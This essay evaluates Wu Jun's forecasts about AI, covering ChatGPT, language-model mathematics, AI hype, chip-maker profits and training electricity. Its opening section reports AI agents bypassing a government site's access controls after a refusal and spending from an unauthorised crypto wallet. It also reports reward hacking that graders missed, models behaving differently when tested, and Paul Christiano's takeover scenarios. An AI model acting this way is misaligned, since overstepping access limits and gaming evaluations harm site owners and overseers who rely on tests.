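AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, have provided a practical test of the argument about authorship. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most took place in May or June, and the company often learned of them only months later.

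In one case, an agent looking for hospital data got around a government website's access controls after the site refused its request. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was allowed or ethical, and the model went ahead anyway.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has offered an explanation for such incidents. Developers often use an automated grader to decide which attempts to reward during training. If a model cheats and the grader misses it, the cheating is rewarded and becomes more likely. OpenAI's grader in the hospital case did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. People wrote the training procedure, but it produced behaviour they did not want, a possibility that Wu's argument rules out.

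The 19 cases show that a developer can build a system and still fail to notice for months what it has done. They don't amount to machines controlling people. OpenAI investigated them, tightened its security and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. The cases also don't show how often such incidents happen, because the company has not compared them with the total number of tasks its agents performed.

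### Warnings of a takeover

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned there of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the American military. This is close to what Wu meant by control, so the two men really do disagree.

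Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a system powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Assuming a takeover would need such a system, the two figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover if one is built. He also thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

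These are one expert's judgements, and nobody has a track record of forecasting takeovers. Christiano's point about testing has firmer support. He said in a lecture that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This weakens the obvious repair to Wu's argument, that makers can check what they have made, because a developer who didn't write a model's behaviour line by line has to learn about it by testing.

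Still, no AI has taken control of a country or done anything similar in the decade since Wu wrote. Bill Gates, who now calls AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in an interview published in Chinese by Huxiu (2026) that existing models do not threaten human extinction. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told The Economist's editor, in a conversation that DoNews (2026) translated, that people are still in control in 2026. He is more afraid that they will hand over important decisions for convenience or competition. Wu's 2020 edition has a section titled "Decision-making power given away" (被出让的决策权), but it is in the chapter on business, and the preface doesn't connect the idea with control.

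Wu's conclusion that machines will not control people (first edition) is not yet due. It has held so far, but because it has no end date, it could still fail and can never be finally confirmed. His reasoning (2020 edition) is not borne out, because it implies that machines behave only as their programmers wrote them to, and OpenAI's agents have repeatedly done otherwise. According to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi told a forum in Beijing in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing people had always existed and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it. Zeng's position is better because he treats control as a job people have to do, whereas Wu treats it as a consequence of having written the code.

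### The power of the makers

Wu warned in the first edition that the makers of intelligent machines can control people. This warning has held up better than his reassurance, though it is too vague to score as a forecast because he doesn't say which makers, what sort of control or how much. The concern is still current. Gates complained that each AI company races ahead because it believes it is best suited to be in charge of the technology, and that as a result nobody is careful.

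The two dangers may also be hard to tell apart. Christiano suggested that if a government tried to shut down a dangerous AI, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI itself was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing it. An AI could encourage the confusion and recruit human allies. Wu's distinction between machines and their makers would not help that person much.

Wu also writes that nobody can stop technological progress and that people should seize the opportunity rather than resist. Harari objects to this kind of claim because it excuses the people developing AI from responsibility for what they do. Christiano wants AI laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. If Wu is right that AI's makers hold the power, they are also best placed to slow its development.

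## What Wu Jun said about ChatGPT and later models

Wu reacted to ChatGPT as calmly as he had to AlphaGo. In a livestreamed talk on 3 April, he argued that it was no revolution and that most people should neither fear it nor expect to get rich from it. Chinese sites for software developers circulated condensed versions of the talk, including 21CTO's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution*. 21CTO's version doesn't give the year, but it was almost certainly 2023, because Wu describes a Chinese craze for the first version of ChatGPT, and by April 2024 China had dozens of its own chatbots.

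The condensed versions agree on Wu's arguments but not on all his numbers. In a comparison about electricity, 21CTO gives the distance driven by Teslas as 200,000 miles, while dbaplus Community's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution* gives it as 200,000 kilometres. According to Programmer DD's *Why ChatGPT Sparks Panic and What Its Real Technical Foundations Are*, Wu once needed 20 servers and three months to train a model with 2,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). 21CTO gives six million parameters for what seems to be the same model, which is far more plausible.

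Wu opened with a story about Columbus, who knew a lunar eclipse was coming and used it to frighten Jamaican islanders into giving him food. Wu said that people attribute what they don't understand to the gods. He had made the same point in his preface with the man from Qi. The islanders did have good reason to fear Columbus, though not the eclipse, so the story doesn't quite support his point.

### Predicting the next word

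Wu's explanation of ChatGPT starts from the language model, the P(W) of his old speech recognisers. The probability of a whole sequence of words is a product:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. To write text, a program works out the probability of every possible next word, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

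The older models calculated these probabilities by counting, and based them on only the previous word or two. Suppose a collection of text contains "sky" 200 times, and "is" follows it 50 times. The chance of "is" after "sky" is 50/200, or 0.25. Suppose "is" appears 10,000 times and "blue" follows it 20 times, a chance of 0.002. In a model that uses only the previous word, the chance that "is blue" follows "sky" is 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005.

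Suppose the model uses the previous two words instead. If "blue" follows "sky is" 15 times out of 50, the probability of "blue" rises to 0.3, and the probability of the whole continuation rises to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The surprise of seeing "blue", in Shannon's units, drops from about 9 bits to 1.7.

Looking back further should help even more, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and most of them never occur in any collection. A count of zero would make every sentence containing that sequence impossible. Engineers worked around this by moving a little probability to unseen sequences, but they still couldn't look back more than a few words. In his doctoral research, Wu tried to use the topic and grammar of the text so that words further back could affect the prediction.

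### What has changed since IBM

Wu traced language models to Fred Jelinek's team, which built them for speech recognition at IBM from 1972. Shannon had generated rough English in 1948 by choosing each word according to the one before. Jelinek later ran the laboratory at Johns Hopkins where Wu was a student. Wu said the underlying mathematics had stayed the same while computing power, data and training methods had improved enormously.

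That is true of the equation above, which still describes how ChatGPT produces text. But a neural network now supplies the probabilities. It represents words as lists of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists, so what it learns from "the sky is blue" also helps with "the sea is blue". This largely solves the problem of the missing counts and lets the model use much more of the preceding text. According to lecture slides from Shandong University, the limit was 512 tokens for the first GPT, 1,024 for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3. Some later models can use a million.

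By Wu's figures, models also grew from about six million parameters in the 1990s to about 200 billion in the first ChatGPT, a factor of more than 30,000.

Wu's summary obscures a change in how language models are trained. *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* (Xu Yingjin, 2023), a philosophical article on ChatGPT's limits, divides the training into four stages. The model first learns to predict the next token from a mass of internet text, and then to imitate good answers. Developers next train a second model to score answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that score highly. According to Programmer DD, Wu did mention that human reviewers judge the output. But the last stage changes the meaning of the model's probabilities, which at first estimate what a person would write next and afterwards favour whatever the scoring rewarded. Jelinek's speech models had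 no such stage, and much of language models' later progress in mathematics and programming came from it.

### Revolution or fashion

Many experts shared Wu's view of the technology. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary" and "well put together" (Fortune, 2023). Wu's own evidence was a question-answering system at Google that could explain in 2014 why the sky is blue. He had led that work, so he knew what the system could do, but one good answer is weak evidence that ChatGPT's abilities were not new.

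A familiar technology can also have revolutionary effects. James Watt's steam engine improved on a design half a century old, and Wu counts steam as a revolution. He could fairly reply that he had announced the intelligence revolution in 2016 and that ChatGPT was just the next step in it. On its own, "no new revolution" is too vague to score, because reasonable people use "revolution" differently.

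Wu also said that China had overhyped blockchain and the metaverse and was now doing the same with ChatGPT. This comparison implied that paying customers would drift away, which has not happened. Anthropic's revenue rose from $400 million in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and its annual rate passed $60 billion by June 2026, according to a speech by the industry adviser An Xiaopeng.

Wu, who lived in the United States, also said that Americans had largely stopped talking about ChatGPT. He was wrong, though there was a little evidence for his claim at the time. Hu Lin (2023), in slides for a Chinese university library, showed searches for ChatGPT peaking on 7 February, but the slides date from early March, too early to know whether searches would later pass that peak. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, and at the end of that month more than a thousand people signed an open letter from an American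 non-profit asking laboratories to pause work on anything stronger. Columbia Journalism Review's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023) covered a debate that was still active ten days after Wu's talk.

Wu was right about the people selling the hype. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that Tencent was removing ChatGPT-related apps from WeChat and that Alibaba had taken down ChatGPT accounts for sale on its shopping site Taobao. Gordon (2023) reported in *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I.* that Beijing's state media were giving much the same warning a week after Wu's talk.

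### The parrot and the proof

Wu's boldest claim in the talk was that ChatGPT assembles its answers from existing text, like a parrot, and creates no new knowledge. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and colleagues, had made the parrot comparison famous. Wu illustrated his claim with two poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. A program that took about two days to code had produced them by cutting old poems into groups of two or three characters and stringing the most likely groups together. He said this worked because such poems have a fixed form, as weekly reports and financial news do.

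The parrot comparison was a poor fit even in 2023, because ChatGPT invented court cases that no one had ever written down. The cases were false, so they hardly count as knowledge, but they show that the model was not just repeating what it had read. A language model gives some probability to sentences that have never appeared anywhere, including some true ones.

By 2026 some of them were important theorems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted two long-standing assumptions in computer science. The first is about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Comparing pairs takes on the order of n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The second is about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the assumed limit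 was n³ for n points. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

This result won't make programs run faster in practice. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, and the overhead of the complicated method would outweigh that saving. Halving the steps would take a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ entries, a number with 377 digits. The result matters because computer scientists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster, and those arguments no longer support that conclusion. No existing text contained the proof, since the experts believed the opposite.

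The evidence doesn't support Wu's parrot claim. He was talking about the ChatGPT of April 2023, which couldn't have done this, but he based his conclusion on the method, saying that a model built on existing text could only give existing text back. The Anthropic model is a descendant of the same method, with more reinforcement learning.

The proof also undercuts his advice about work. Wu said ChatGPT mainly threatened people who repackage information, such as makers of derivative short videos and writers of routine copy, while researchers and true creators were safe. The fall in freelance writing jobs after ChatGPT's release fits his warning, though young programmers have lost ground as well. He considered researchers and creators safe because he thought machines couldn't produce original results. That reason no longer holds, although mathematicians still have their jobs and two of them were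 needed to improve this proof.

### Who makes the money

Wu thought that few could afford to build such models, so the sellers of computing power would gain most. This was his best forecast of the evening. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, more than Anthropic's sales for a year at the June rate.

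So far, spending has followed the pattern Wu described. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion more on computing in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *AI产业进入2.0阶段，不要说泡沫更应该是调整* (2026). The article also describes investors asking when this spending will pay for itself. Nvidia's shares fell about 16% over six trading days in November, erasing some $669 billion of market value. If the model companies can't earn enough to keep buying, Nvidia's lead will shrink.

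Kai-Fu Lee's experience supports Wu's point about cost. In March 2023 Lee announced Project AI 2.0, a plan to build something well beyond a Chinese ChatGPT (Cheng, 2023, *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China*). By early 2025 his company had given up training the largest models. DeepSeek is a counterexample, but a hedge fund backed it.

Wu had changed his mind about how much money AI needs, without saying so. In 2019 he had argued that it needed little financing. Four years later he estimated that the hardware for training ChatGPT cost about $1 billion, and he told small players not to try.

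He was less fair to ordinary users, who in his account gain very little. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without paying, so revenue figures don't measure any benefit they get.

### Three thousand Teslas

Wu said that training a model like ChatGPT took as much electricity as 3,000 Teslas use in driving 200,000 miles each. A Tesla needs roughly 0.3 kWh a mile, so each car would use 60,000 kWh over that distance, and all of them together would use

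3,000 × 200,000 × 0.3 kWh = 180 million kWh,

or 180 GWh. If Wu said kilometres, the total is about 112 GWh.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, or about 1.3 GWh. According to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*, that would power about 130 American homes for a year. It would also run 21 Teslas for 200,000 miles. Wu's figure is 140 times as high, or 87 times if the distance is in kilometres. Sajjad Moazeni, an engineer at the University of Washington, gives a looser estimate of a year's electricity for more than 1,000 American households. That is more than 10 GWh, still far below Wu's figure.

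GPT-3 is a reasonable stand-in because OpenAI built the first ChatGPT on a descendant of it, and its 175 billion parameters are close to Wu's 200 billion. The estimate covers one successful training run and excludes failed runs, earlier experiments and chip manufacture. OpenAI has never published a total for ChatGPT, but those extras would have to use around a hundred times as much electricity as the run itself for Wu's number to be right. He probably overstated the electricity for a single run by a factor of about a hundred. The comparison doesn't show how much electricity later, much larger models used.

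Wu was right that AI would need a lot of electricity, but he also left out what a model uses once people are running it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a typical question to ChatGPT takes about 0.3 watt-hours, and OpenAI said in July 2025 that it was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, ChatGPT would use 0.75 GWh a day, which would match the electricity used to train GPT-3 in under two days and Wu's 180 GWh in eight months.

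### Wu and other Chinese commentators

Others in China held similar views in 2023. In an article on chat software, Xu Yingjin called ChatGPT a combination of old chatbots and deep learning with no real scientific innovation, and attributed its success to brute investment. One of the experts in China Daily's *Is ChatGPT a high-tech breakthrough?* (2023) described it as progress, not a revolution. The economist Wen Yi considered it a milestone in the third industrial revolution that did not signal a fourth, according to Antai College of Economics and Management's *Wen Yi* (2023).

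Others considered ChatGPT much more important. Panelists in the discussion Jiang reported on called it a watershed, perhaps comparable to the moon landing. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, suggested it would bring a new industrial revolution, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. The science writer Wan Weigang opened his book *拐点* ("Turning Point") with a chapter on the birth of a new form of intelligence.

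Wu's view contrasts most sharply with that of Zeng Yi, who signed the open letter for a pause. Zeng told Shen Qiusha (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao, that large models were developing fast enough to turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks. He doubted that six months would be enough to prepare. A few days after the letter, Wu told his audience that there was nothing to fear. The condensed versions of his talk include no response to the letter.

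### What Wu has said since

Wu's more recent statements are mostly advice. The best known is the list of ten "clear-headed understandings" for the AI age in *吴军：AI时代，我们该有的10个清醒认知*, which Liu Run and Haiyan (2026) drew from a livestream of more than four hours. Liu, a business writer, reposted the article on 6 June 2026. According to its introduction, the craze for "lobster", the Chinese nickname for the AI agent OpenClaw, had just passed. A Sina article on *燎原* places that craze in spring 2026, so at least the introduction dates from then.

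The ten headings come from Liu, who says he sorted the livestream into ten insights of his own. Many of the neatest lines, such as one about attention being the most precious thing in the AI age, are not attributed to Wu. Liu does credit Wu with the central message that most people facing AI should first "accept their fate" (认命). They should admit that they are ordinary and that AI won't turn them into geniuses overnight, then build on good habits. Wu also recommends a general education, because skills such as clear expression, logic and experiment remain useful when knowledge goes out of date.

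In 2026 Wu says that about 98% of children are ordinary, and his advice is to stop dreaming of being an exception. In 2016 he used the same figure for the people who would lose out in the revolution. He had already moved toward his current view in 2023, when he told people to get on with their work instead of chasing opportunities. His newer position is more sensible than the 2016 one, which he comes close to abandoning.

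On 11 July 2026 Wu lectured to about 300 people at the Hainan provincial library on the opportunities and challenges of "AI+" in Hainan's free-trade port. "AI+" is the government's slogan for putting AI into existing industries, and it is very close to Wu's own 2016 formula. Xinhua's report lists the subjects he covered but doesn't quote him. He took questions on training staff and on platforms for trading data, and one listener said he had explained the limits of what large models can do. Another concluded that she should use AI to improve herself instead of worrying that it would replace her, which sounds like Wu but is her summary. It is unclear from the report where he now puts those limits, or whether he still thinks large models are like parrots.

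Wu does not seem to have publicly revisited his 2016 forecasts. The 2020 edition was the natural occasion to do so, but its preface still includes even the outdated forecast about AlphaGo.
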